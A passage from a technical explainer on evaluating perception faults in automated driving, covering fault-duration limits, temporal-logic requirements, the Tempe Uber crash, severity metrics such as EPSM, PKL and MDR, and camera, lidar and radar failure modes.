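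Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their predictions on a complete driving system in a simulator, with a tracker that bridges nine misses. Their model predicted that the car could safely miss a stationary vehicle for 7 frames if it had not yet detected the vehicle, and for 16 if it had. They then deleted the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the moment the model identified as most dangerous, and ran each case 100 times. With 23 missed frames there were no collisions. With 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed in all of them.

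The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate at full power whenever it lost sight of the vehicle. The steep rise within four frames supports using how long an error lasts as the criterion for a fault. The exact limit is less certain, since a true collision rate of up to about 3% could produce no collisions in 100 runs. The limit also applies only to this combination of detector, tracker, planner and brakes, and a new tracker would change it even if the detector stayed the same.

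### Rules about time in formal logic

The usual frame-by-frame scores for perception ignore how frames relate to each other, so *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a temporal logic whose rules a program can check on recorded perception output. The paper's first example rule requires perception to assign each newly detected object a class within one second and then keep that class until the object disappears.

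In STPL's notation, one way to write this rule is

□ ∀*a*@*x*. □ ∀*b*. ( *a* = *b* → ( (*τ* − *x* > 1 → *C*(*b*) ≠ unknown) ∧ (*C*(*a*) ≠ unknown → *C*(*b*) = *C*(*a*)) ) )

The symbol □ means "in this frame and every later one", and ∀ means "for every object in the frame". The first part picks any object *a* in any frame and stores the time of that frame as *x*. The second part goes through every object *b* in that frame and all later ones, where *τ* is the current time and *C* gives an object's class. If *b* is the same object as *a*, two conditions apply:

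1. If more than one second has passed since *x*, the object must have a class.
2. If the object already had a class at *x*, it must have the same class now.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example from KITTI in which a detector labels a cyclist correctly in two frames and as a pedestrian in the third. This breaks the second condition. The check needs no reference data because it only compares the detector's outputs with each other. For the same reason, it cannot catch the error if the detector labels the cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame.

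If the rule is too strict, developers can instead require the right class in at least four of any five consecutive frames. Two wrong frames in a row violate this requirement, so it is still stricter than 80% accuracy over a whole recording, which would allow a long run of errors.

STPL formulas are either true or false. Some temporal logics can also return a signed margin, which is positive if the output satisfies the rule and negative if the output breaks it. Signal Temporal Logic, a language for quantities such as distance and speed, is the best-known example. For the rule "the overestimate is below 5 m", the margin in each frame is 5 m minus the overestimate. If the rule must always hold, the overall margin is the smallest over the frames in question, and if it must hold at some point, the overall margin is the largest.

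Suppose perception overestimates the distance to the stationary vehicle by 1, 7, 6, 2 and 1 m in five successive frames. The margins below a 5 m limit are 4, −2, −1, 3 and 4 m. The rule "always below 5 m" takes the smallest of these, −2 m, so the output breaks the rule. A more tolerant rule allows the error to exceed 5 m for up to two frames in a row. To calculate its margin, a program finds the largest margin in each run of three consecutive frames, then takes the smallest of these results. This gives +3 m, so the output satisfies the rule.

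Testers can use the margin to search for failures, because a falling margin shows that a simulated scenario is getting closer to one. But a margin in metres can fail to show how close the output is to breaking a rule about duration. If the fourth overestimate were 6 m instead of 2 m, that single frame would lower the tolerant rule's margin from +3 to −1 m. Some versions of the logic therefore measure the margin in time. Classes are harder to grade with a margin, because there is no natural distance between "bicycle" and "vehicle".

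### The Tempe crash

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, where there was no crosswalk, when the Uber test car hit her in Tempe. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s, the same speed as the car in the running example. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how its software had interpreted her:

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
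|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
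| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of the object's class, such as driving along a lane, and from the object's past positions. It discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's class. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 s before impact but did not brake for the next second, because Uber had programmed that delay out of concern about false alarms. By then, the braking it was permitted to apply could no longer prevent the crash, so it only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 s before impact.

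With the braking assumed in the running example, a car at this speed needs 43.3 m to stop. Uber's car covered that distance in about 2.2 s. A later warning could still have helped, because Herzberg was moving and the car only had to slow down enough to let her pass. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which was inactive while Uber's software was driving. It would have braked 1.4 s before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

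The system detected Herzberg 5.6 s before impact and tracked her until the crash, so a fault model that counts only missed detections would have shown no error, however short a gap in detection it allowed.

The STPL rule does better. The lidar gave her a class exactly one second after first detecting her, just in time to satisfy the rule. But the output broke the rule no later than 3.8 s before impact, when the class began to alternate and the car was still more than 70 m away. This result depends on Hekmatnejad and colleagues' assumption that the tracker gives each object a permanent identifier. If the tracker had assigned a new identifier at every change of class, each identifier would have had a constant class and the check would have found no fault. Their program analyses recordings after a drive, so it could not have stopped this car, but it could have exposed the weakness in earlier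 test data.

A stable classification would not have been enough either. From 2.6 to 1.5 s before impact, the software consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle, an understandable result for someone pushing one. For almost all of that time, it still predicted that she would move along the next lane. In STEAM's terms, this is a sequence of prediction errors. For 4.1 s, from the first detection until 1.5 s before impact, no predicted path entered the car's lane. A limit on the duration of such errors would have caught this only if engineers had required the system to expect people to cross away from crosswalks.

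The one-second delay before braking involved no perception error. The car travelled about 19 m in that time, more than the 16 m that the example car lost to eight missed frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's procedure could have exposed this problem earlier, because engineers check whether the intended behaviour is safe before they add errors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and removed the delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. It classified Herzberg correctly 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 s before that time. The new version also had other changes, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the past positions.

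## Grading the severity of a perception fault

A limit on duration separates faults from tolerable errors, but it does not grade the faults. In the running example, the car hits the stationary vehicle whether perception misses it for nine frames or for fifteen, yet the two collisions are very different. After *n* missed frames from 60 m onwards, perception reports the vehicle at 60 − 2*n* metres. The car covers 10 m before it brakes, so for *n* from 9 to 25 it hits the vehicle at

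*v* = √(20² − 2 × 6 × (50 − 2*n*)) = √(24*n* − 200)

Because of the square root, the first missed frames beyond the limit increase the impact speed most. The ninth miss turns a safe stop into an impact at 4 m/s, while the fifteenth adds only about 1 m/s.

What the car hits matters as much as how fast. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a regression fitted to real pedestrian accidents. For an impact at *V* km/h and a pedestrian aged *A*, the probability of death or serious injury is

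*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(2.9893 − 0.0013*V*² − 0.0286*A*))

A similar formula gives the probability of death alone. If a pedestrian aged 40 stood in place of the vehicle, the results would be:

| Missed frames | Impact speed | Death or serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.0 m/s (14 km/h) | 17% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) | 24% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 9.4 m/s (34 km/h) | 41% | 1% |
| 15 | 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) | 70% | 3% |

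For belted car occupants, the limits Czarnecki and Kuwajima use would place these four impacts in injury classes S0, S1, S2 and S3.

Impact speed is the most direct measure of severity, but developers can calculate it only if they know how the car responds to the fault. Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no collisions, and the recorded car was not acting on the detector under test. Researchers have therefore proposed several substitutes that they can compute from recordings.

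### Recall by collision risk

One simple approach is to calculate recall separately for objects that pose different risks. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort the real objects into three ranks:

- *Imminent:* the object and the car will collide if both keep their speed and heading.
- *Potential:* they could collide if they accelerate, brake or swerve as hard as physically possible.
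- *Other:* they cannot collide within the period considered.

The recall for rank *k* is TP*ₖ* / (TP*ₖ* + FN*ₖ*), where TP*ₖ* and FN*ₖ* are the numbers of detected and missed objects in that rank. An object counts as detected if the reported box covers at least 80% of it in the image, even if the detector assigns the wrong class.

The period considered is the time the car needs to stop, including its delay *l*:

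*T* = (*v* + *a* × *l*) / *a* + *l*

With the example car's values, *T* is (20 + 3) / 6 + 0.5 = 4.3 s. The car would travel 87 m in that time at a constant 20 m/s, so the stationary vehicle is an imminent risk well before it is 60 m away. To find potential collisions, the method draws a circle of radius ½*at*² around the position each road user would reach after *t* seconds at constant velocity. A collision is possible if two circles come close enough for the vehicles to touch.

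Bansal and colleagues applied this to 24 recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. Of 27,973 labelled objects, 952 posed a potential risk and none posed an imminent one, so they could not calculate recall for the most important rank. They tested YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, detectors that are now mainly of historical interest. Recall for potential risks followed the same trend as ordinary recall but was less affected by low image resolution, probably because risky objects tend to be close and therefore large.

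The ranks separate a missed car in the lane from one in a distant car park, but two misses in the same rank can lead to impacts at 4 m/s and 12.6 m/s. The ranks also exclude ghost detections, so the researchers recommend reporting precision as well.

### One score for a whole scene

Other researchers combine many aspects of perception into a single number. Volk and colleagues first presented *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* in 2020. In simplified form, their score is

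*S* = *f*_c × *f*_t × (*w*_D × *S*_D + *w*_T × *S*_T)

*S*_D and *S*_T measure the quality of detection and tracking, and the weights *w*_D and *w*_T add up to 1. The factor *f*_t lowers the score for late detections. The factor *f*_c depends on the worst collision that a missed object could cause:

| Likely effect of the collision | *f*_c |
|---|---|
| None or almost none | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
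| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

A single missed object can therefore reduce the score to zero. In a scene from KITTI, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no ghosts, which gives a recall of 56% and a precision of 100%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was 0. (The researchers had raised the recorded speeds to create the collision.)

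The score can also rank detectors differently from average precision. In the original tests on KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). Both detectors are long outdated, but the reversal shows that the score contains information that average precision lacks.

The zero is a crude way to express severity. Once a missed cyclist has brought the score to zero, missing a second cyclist cannot lower it further. The time factor is too lenient, because it reaches zero only when an object has gone undetected for as long as the car takes to brake to a standstill. For the example car this is 3.3 s, in which it travels 67 m at full speed and could already have hit the object.

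EPSM, which several of the same researchers published in 2025, replaces the four steps with injury regressions. Each missed object receives a weight *w* = *C* × *I*. The criticality *C* runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how soon and how closely the object and the car will meet. The severity *I* also runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the predicted injuries. The object score is

*S*_obj = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

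where *c*ᵢ is the criticality of object *i*. The factors 16 and 4 are meant to emphasise the two worst misses. This requires sorting the objects from the highest weight to the lowest, although the paper describes the opposite order.

EPSM also scores lane detection and combines the two results so that the worse one dominates. It then adjusts the total when they interact. For example, a missed car in the next lane becomes more dangerous if the system also misjudges the boundary of its own lane.

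Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents. Object detection had a high mean F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.974, but the mean safety score was only 0.552. In one scene where the detector missed a vehicle approaching from the left, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The researchers generated the detections with controllable statistical sensor models rather than real detectors, and they did not check whether low scores predict crashes.

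EPSM's labels understate the danger to the 40-year-old pedestrian. After fifteen missed frames, the probability of death or serious injury is 70%, which EPSM converts to a severity of 0.56. If the pedestrian is the only object, *C* cancels out of the formula and the object score is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, which EPSM labels "bad, low probability of minor injuries". If the detector also finds four other equally critical objects, the score rises to 0.61, labelled "good, low risk of bodywork damage", although the pedestrian is in just as much danger. The labels have also changed between versions, with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 rated "good" in 2020 and "bad" in 2025.

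### Effects on the planner

A planner-centred measure grades a perception error by how much it changes the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the surrounding objects. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) compares the two predictions:

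PKL = Σ D_KL( *p*(*x* | true objects) ‖ *p*(*x* | detected objects) ), summed over moments in the next 4 s

Here *x* is the car's position at each moment. D_KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)) over all positions. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. A ghost adds a great deal to PKL if it is just ahead of the car, but almost nothing if it is in a distant field.

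In a test of PKL, people judged which of two flawed detections of the same scene was more dangerous. The pairs were chosen so that PKL and NDS, the nuScenes score, ranked them in opposite order. Across 730 responses covering 75 scenes, people's choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. Comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the car's name in the survey) suggest that some of them misunderstood the task. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) later rescored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL was somewhat correlated with mean average precision but responded differently to dense traffic, higher speeds, bends and junctions.

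*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects to PKL mainly because a large change of plan is not always harmful. Suppose that a planner choosing between stopping and driving on stops for the stationary vehicle with probability 0.99 when perception is perfect, but with probability 0.01 when perception misses the vehicle. The divergence is 4.5. It is also 4.5 if a ghost in an empty lane raises the probability of stopping from 0.01 to 0.99, although this error leads to needless braking and the first leads to a collision. The paper proposes measuring the loss in the planner's expected utility instead, which can reflect this difference if the planner's goals do.

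Planner-centred measures have also done poorly as predictors of collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system and let it drive 36 routes in CARLA. They then compared the number of collisions with several scores:

| Score | Correlation with collisions (absolute value) |
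|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | 0.955 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

The two planner-centred measures came last, even though they used the planner that drove the car. They are simpler than PKL, which the study did not test. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 16 detectors. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.44 to 0.92 for the average change in path and 0.75 to 0.97 for NDS. These intervals assume that the detectors were independent, but they were two versions of each of eight designs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Still, the results give no reason to replace simple distance weighting with a planner.

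The severity of a perception fault also depends on the planner. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution images and measured the change in a driving system's loss, a penalty for bad decisions. Higher resolution increased the loss in 34–62% of the frames where the loss changed, depending on the dataset and driving system. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but wrongly placed it in the car's path, so the car braked hard. On nuScenes, higher resolution changed the loss of both a braking controller and a learned planner in 79 frames, and in 40 of them it helped one and harmed the other.

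Cong and Luong also used PKL to choose the frames where higher resolution would help most. PKL captured 87% of the possible gain when they compared the planner's output with its own output under perfect perception, but only 36% when they compared it with how the recorded car drove. The utility-based measure from 2023 showed a similar drop, from 85% to 38%. A planner-centred score therefore grades a fault for one planner, and developers have to recalculate it when they change the planner.

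### The effort needed to avoid a collision

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) grades severity without needing a planner. It measures, in physical units, the braking or steering that an error would require, with separate measures for ghost objects and missed objects.

*False Speed Reduction* (FSR) is for ghosts. In each frame, the car at speed *v* would have to slow to the ghost's speed *u* before reaching it. If the ghost is *R* metres away and the reaction time is *t*_r, the required deceleration is

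*a* = (*v* − *u*)² / (2 × (*R* − (*v* − *u*) × *t*_r))

FSR is the average of these values multiplied by the number of seconds the ghost lasts. Suppose a stationary ghost appears 60 m ahead of the example car and lasts five frames (0.5 s). The required deceleration rises from 4.0 to 4.8 m/s² and averages 4.4 m/s², so the FSR is 2.2 m/s.

*Maximum Deceleration Rate* (MDR) is for missed objects. It is the hardest braking that the object would have required in any frame in which perception missed it. Because the object is real, the calculation includes its acceleration *a*_o. A program solves two equations for the car's deceleration *a*:

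*t*_b = (*v* − *u* − *a*_o × *t*_r) / (*a* + *a*_o)

*v* × *t*_r + *v* × *t*_b − ½ × *a* × *t*_b² = *R* + *u* × (*t*_r + *t*_b) + ½ × *a*_o × (*t*_r + *t*_b)²

The time *t*_b runs from the start of braking until the car and the object have the same speed. In the second equation, they are also at the same place at that moment, so *a* is the gentlest braking that avoids a collision. For a stationary object, *a* = *v*² / (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*_r)). Values above 10 m/s² count as 10, roughly the limit of emergency braking.

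*Lateral Evasion Acceleration* (LEA) applies to both kinds of error and measures how sharply the car would have to swerve. To pass an object, the centres of the two vehicles must be at least *w* apart sideways, which is 2.3 m for two cars 1.8 m wide and a margin of 0.5 m. If the vehicles will be only *d* apart without steering, and *T* seconds remain after the reaction time, then

LEA = 2 × (*w* − |*d*|) / *T*²

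If |*d*| is already *w* or more, LEA is zero.

Thresholds divide each measure into four zones:

| Zone | MDR (m/s²) | FSR (m/s) | LEA (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | below 2 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Critical | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Imminent | above 6 | above 5 | above 4 |

The MDR limits follow an existing scale that runs from comfortable to emergency braking. Kaul and colleagues compare the highest FSR limit with a criterion of about 3.5 m/s that the consumer test programme Euro NCAP uses for false activations of emergency brakes. The LEA limits range from a comfortable lane change to the risk of rolling over.

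The running example shows how these grades relate to impact speed. The table uses the example's 0.5 s delay and calculates LEA for a car that keeps its speed:

| Missed frames | MDR (m/s²) | Zone by MDR | LEA (m/s²) | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | Critical | 0.7 | No collision |
| 8 | 5.6 | Critical | 1.4 | No collision |
| 9 | 5.9 | Critical | 1.6 | 4.0 m/s |
| 10 | 6.3 | Imminent | 1.8 | 6.3 m/s |
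| 12 | 7.1 | Imminent | 2.3 | 9.4 m/s |
| 15 | 9.1 | Imminent | 3.8 | 12.6 m/s |

MDR ranks the faults correctly, and its boundary at 6 m/s² is close to the point where this car can no longer stop. But it grades a single missed frame as critical, although that fault is harmless. Even with perfect perception, the car would need 4.0 m/s² to stop within 60 m, so most of the grade comes from the situation rather than the error. Subtracting the deceleration required at the first missed frame would isolate the effect of the fault. MDR also reaches its cap after 16 missed frames, when the impact speed is 13.6 m/s, so that collision gets the same value as one at the full 20 m/s.

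LEA adds the option of steering. After nine missed frames the car can no longer stop in time, but a moderate swerve would avoid the vehicle if the next lane is free. LEA does not show whether that lane is free.

### Fewer ghosts but more braking

Kaul and colleagues evaluated three perception pipelines on the validation recordings of two datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Two pipelines use lidar alone: a detector called Megvii with the tracker AB3DMOT, and CenterPoint. The third, BEVFusion, combines lidar and cameras. The researchers counted errors by track, so a ghost that lasts 20 frames under one identity is one error. The results for ghost cars were:

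| Dataset | Pipeline | Ghost tracks | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 56,614 | 5,315 |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 108,054 | 12,025 |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 7,490 | 1,780 |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced 10% fewer ghosts than CenterPoint but caused 51% more unnecessary braking. Kaul and colleagues attribute the extra braking to AB3DMOT's ghosts lasting longer. A developer who counted only false positives would have chosen the pipeline that caused more unnecessary braking. On Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT had both fewer ghosts and less unnecessary braking.

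BEVFusion was clearly best on ghosts, but on nuScenes it was worst on missed cars, with a total MDR of 9,766 m/s² against 7,550 for AB3DMOT. All three pipelines used a confidence threshold of 0.1, but their confidence scores mean different things, so the same threshold does not make them equally strict. Another threshold could change the comparison.

The braking totals are also questionable because FSR is calculated from the speed of the recorded car, which never reacted to the ghosts. A real car would have slowed down and then needed less braking. One ghost on nuScenes lasted 24 frames, or 12 s, and required only gentle braking, averaging 1.46 m/s², yet its FSR was 17.5 m/s. The worst ghost had an FSR of 200 m/s, several times highway speed. FSR is therefore an index of braking effort over time rather than the speed a car would lose.

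The averaging makes this worse. It includes only the frames that require braking, but the average is then multiplied by the ghost's whole lifetime. A ghost that lasts 20 s and requires 10 m/s² in a single frame would score 200 m/s, while adding up the braking frame by frame would give 5 m/s. This favours pipelines with short-lived ghosts, so it may account for part of AB3DMOT's higher total on nuScenes. Recalculating the totals with the frame-by-frame sum would show whether it does.

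### Collision filters and matching rules

The braking formulas consider only the distance along the road. They would require an emergency stop for a car parked 20 m to the side, so a filter first has to remove objects that the car cannot hit. Kaul and colleagues mainly use reachable sets. They draw an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position to cover where the vehicle could be if it braked, accelerated or swerved within moderate limits. If the ellipses of the car and the object overlap within 5 s, the filter keeps the object.

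These ellipses grow quickly, extending 0.9 + *t*² metres to either side after *t* seconds, or 25.9 m after 5 s. Two vehicles driving side by side can therefore be almost 52 m apart and still count as a possible collision. The filter does not use lanes or kerbs, so it also includes oncoming traffic and objects off the road. As a result, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR on nuScenes were off the ego vehicle's path, at a median sideways distance of more than 20 m.

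The alternative filter predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether their outlines overlap. The choice between the two changes the results drastically:

| | Reachable sets | Single predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects admitted | 12,446 (98%) | 303 (2%) |
| Ghosts admitted | 107,937 (93%) | 1,465 (1%) |
| Missed objects rated critical or imminent | 2,946 | 47 |
| Ghosts rated critical or imminent | 12,562 | 99 |

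The wide filter admits too much, while the narrow one overlooks vehicles that might cut in or brake. Kaul and colleagues recommend a filter that uses a map to find the car's intended route, which would be more useful. Until such a filter is used, the number of faults counted as critical will depend more on the filter than on the detector.

The filter also affects how much new information MDR provides. With reachable sets, MDR had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with an older measure, the constant deceleration needed to avoid a crash. The researchers present this as evidence that MDR captures something new. With the narrow filter, the correlation was 0.68, which suggests that part of the difference between the two measures comes from irrelevant objects.

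Before any filter applies, a matching rule decides which objects perception has missed. The evaluation uses the 2 m rule from nuScenes, so an object reported 2.1 m from its true position counts as both a missed object and a ghost. The error may then receive a high MDR and add to FSR, although a planner could easily handle it. Because an error of 1.9 m is given no severity, the graded scale keeps the abrupt cut-off of the ungraded count it is built on. Matching by whether the reported box covers the side of the object that faces the car would reduce this problem.

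Kaul and colleagues conclude that their measures are suitable for finding recordings that deserve a closer look, but not for certifying safety. On nuScenes, 70–84% of missed objects and 76–93% of ghosts fell in the safe zone even with the wide filter, so engineers looking for such recordings could set most errors aside and inspect the rest.

### Validating a severity scale

Severity grades imply that faults with higher grades have worse consequences. To test this, researchers need a record of consequences that does not depend on the scale.

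Such records are scarce. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) tested several established measures on 161,744 simulated frames, many of them from accidents. Time to collision, the most widely used measure, identified only 8% of the objects labelled critical. The best established measure, based on safe distances, had an F1 score of 0.35. But there is no standard definition of a critical object, and the researchers derived some of the labels from the same measures, so the results partly show how far the measures agree with each other. A random forest trained on the labels reached an F1 score of 0.94, but the researchers had chosen its decision threshold on the test data.

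Collisions in simulation are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's definition of criticality. Schreier and colleagues used them, as did Liao and colleagues when they checked the coverage score. But both studies compared whole detectors, and a score that ranks detectors correctly on average can still give individual faults the wrong severity. Scores may also correlate less with driving outcomes in other settings. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers scores for complete driving models in more simulated towns than earlier work, and reports even weaker correlations with how well the models drove.

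Cong and Luong came closest to testing individual cases. They let a simulated car drive on for 8 s with either the low- or the high-resolution detections and checked whether the outcome changed in the direction that the single-frame loss predicted. The outcome changed in 70 cases, and 57% of those changes were in the predicted direction (95% confidence interval 41% to 73%), so the prediction may be no better than chance.

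A convincing validation of MDR would start with faults of known size, such as 8, 9, 12 and 15 missed frames, and test several complete driving systems on them in simulation. For each system, impact speed should rise with the grade. The test should include stationary, braking and crossing road users, because a scale that works for one may fail for another. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with different filters and matching rules, and report how many of the faults graded safe ended in a collision. For developers who only need to separate severe from non-severe faults, for example to set failure rates, it is enough to show that the boundary between the two is in the right place and that very few severe faults fall below it.

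## How cameras, lidar and radar fail

Impact speeds and injury classes measure how severe the effects of a perception fault are. To prevent the fault, engineers also need to know its cause. A system can miss the same vehicle because of a cracked lens, a delayed image or fog. Causes like these affect the sensor data before any neural network interprets it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often look for such causes with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Guide words start from a wrong output, whereas FMEA starts from a part and asks what happens if it fails. For each part, analysts list the ways it can fail (its failure modes), the causes, the effect on the system and the means of detecting the failure. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, divide the method into four stages:

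1. Identify the failure modes.
2. Establish the causes and effects of each one.
3. Rank them by risk, which combines the probability of a failure with its severity.
4. Act on those with the highest risk.

They applied it to the front camera of an automated car. Light passes through the *lens* and then the *Bayer filter*, a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters that lets one colour through to each pixel. The *image sensor* behind it converts the light into numbers. The *image signal processor* fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, reduces noise and corrects distortion. The *camera body* houses the electronics.

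The analysis lists 26 failures, including these:

| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect on the image | Detection or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Crack | Gravel from other cars' tyres | Lines or more complicated patterns | Software may detect it but can hardly restore the image |
| Lens | Flare | Reflections of the sun inside the lens | A row of coloured spots that can hide objects | Software can reduce it |
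| Lens | Wrong brightness | Defective shutter or iris | Too dark or too bright | An all-black or all-white image is easy to detect |
| Camera body | Electrical failure | Water or an overload | Usually no image | Proper casing and reliable circuits |
| Bayer filter | No colour separation | Defective filter | Wrong colours | Reliable parts |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels | Defective light receivers | Black dots | Circuits in the camera can find and correct them |
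| Image signal processor | No response | Processor failure | No image | Easy to detect, but the image is lost |
| Image signal processor | Colour fringes | Missing correction for the lens | Coloured halos and some blur | Further processing can reduce them |

A camera that delivers no image is relatively easy to deal with because the rest of the system can detect that the image is missing. The other failures still produce an image, which a detector will process. Ceccarelli and Secci found a known remedy for almost every individual failure, but no approach that covered them all. A lidar can also cause a camera failure, because its laser can damage the image sensor and leave bright lines across the picture. Ceccarelli and Secci consider this very rare with current technology.

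They could not complete the third stage, because there were no reference data from which to derive credible risk ratings. Instead, they measured how much each failure harms object detection. They altered images from the KITTI dataset in 130 ways and ran six detectors on them, and also tested some of the failures in a driving simulator. The detector FastBox achieved these scores for cars:

| Failure | Average precision | Range across variants |
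|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Dirt | 86% | 78–87% |
| Cracked lens | 83% | 68–87% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 71% | 38–87% |
| Flare | 60% | – |
| Colour fringes | 10% | 1–23% |
| Defective Bayer filter | below 10% | – |

Failures of the same type can have very different effects. One pattern of raindrops left FastBox's score unchanged, while another more than halved it. Engineers also cannot judge the effect by eye. At one level of blur, a person could still make out the cars, but no detector scored above 60%. The detectors are now old, and none had trained on images with altered colours, so the low scores for colour failures may not apply to current detectors. Some results are also artefacts of the simulation. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a processor that does not fill in the missing colours, the images came out at twice the normal width and height, and several detectors scored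 zero or crashed.

Two of the six detectors use a pair of cameras, and for these the researchers damaged the images from only one camera. Mild colour fringes lowered the detector Disp R-CNN's score for finding cars in the image from 90% to 80%, and its score for placing them in three dimensions from 58% to 2%. Stereo detectors estimate distance by comparing the two images, so the second camera is no backup for this task. An FMEA that ends at the image would not reveal the resulting perception fault, in which the detector finds most of the cars but puts almost all of them in the wrong place.

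### Five origins of sensor faults

Possenti and colleagues reviewed the literature on all three main sensors in November 2026 and sorted the faults by root cause. Their taxonomy has five classes:

| Class | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels | An ageing laser shortens the range | The receiver's amplifier loses strength |
| Environment | Glare from a low sun | Fog scatters the laser light | Echoes take a detour via walls and create ghosts |
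| Calibration | Wrong correction of lens distortion | A shifted mounting displaces all points | The antenna points in the wrong direction |
| Software | A crash stops the flow of images | A filter discards valid points | Slow processing delivers outdated objects |
| Combination | A crack lets in moisture, which condenses | An uneven scanner operates in fog | Heat bends the housing near reflecting walls |

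"Software" here means the software inside the sensor or supplied with it, not the neural networks that interpret the data. Each entry also names the mechanism, the visible symptom and the affected part. For the car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, three of these mechanisms each lead to a different perception fault.

The camera image freezes when the camera's driver software crashes with the vehicle 60 m away, and the system keeps receiving the last good image. Because the vehicle in that image never grows, perception keeps reporting a distance of 60 m. A constant gap implies that the vehicle is moving at the car's own speed of 20 m/s, so the car does not brake. The image is sharp and plausible, so a check of image quality would find nothing wrong, but a check of timestamps and frame sequence could expose the fault.

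*Lidar in fog.* Droplets scatter the laser light on its way out and back. Possenti and colleagues simulate this by multiplying the strength of a return from distance *r* by

exp(−2*σr*), with *σ* = 3.912 / *V*

where *V* is the visibility. If visibility is 100 m, a return from 60 m away has 0.9% of its strength in clear air, and one from 30 m has 10%. The points on the vehicle may become too weak to register, while droplets near the sensor add points that belong to no object. Perception may therefore report the vehicle late or see a ghost just ahead. The formula sets the strength of the simulated fog and does not predict the range of a real lidar, so it cannot show how late the report would be.

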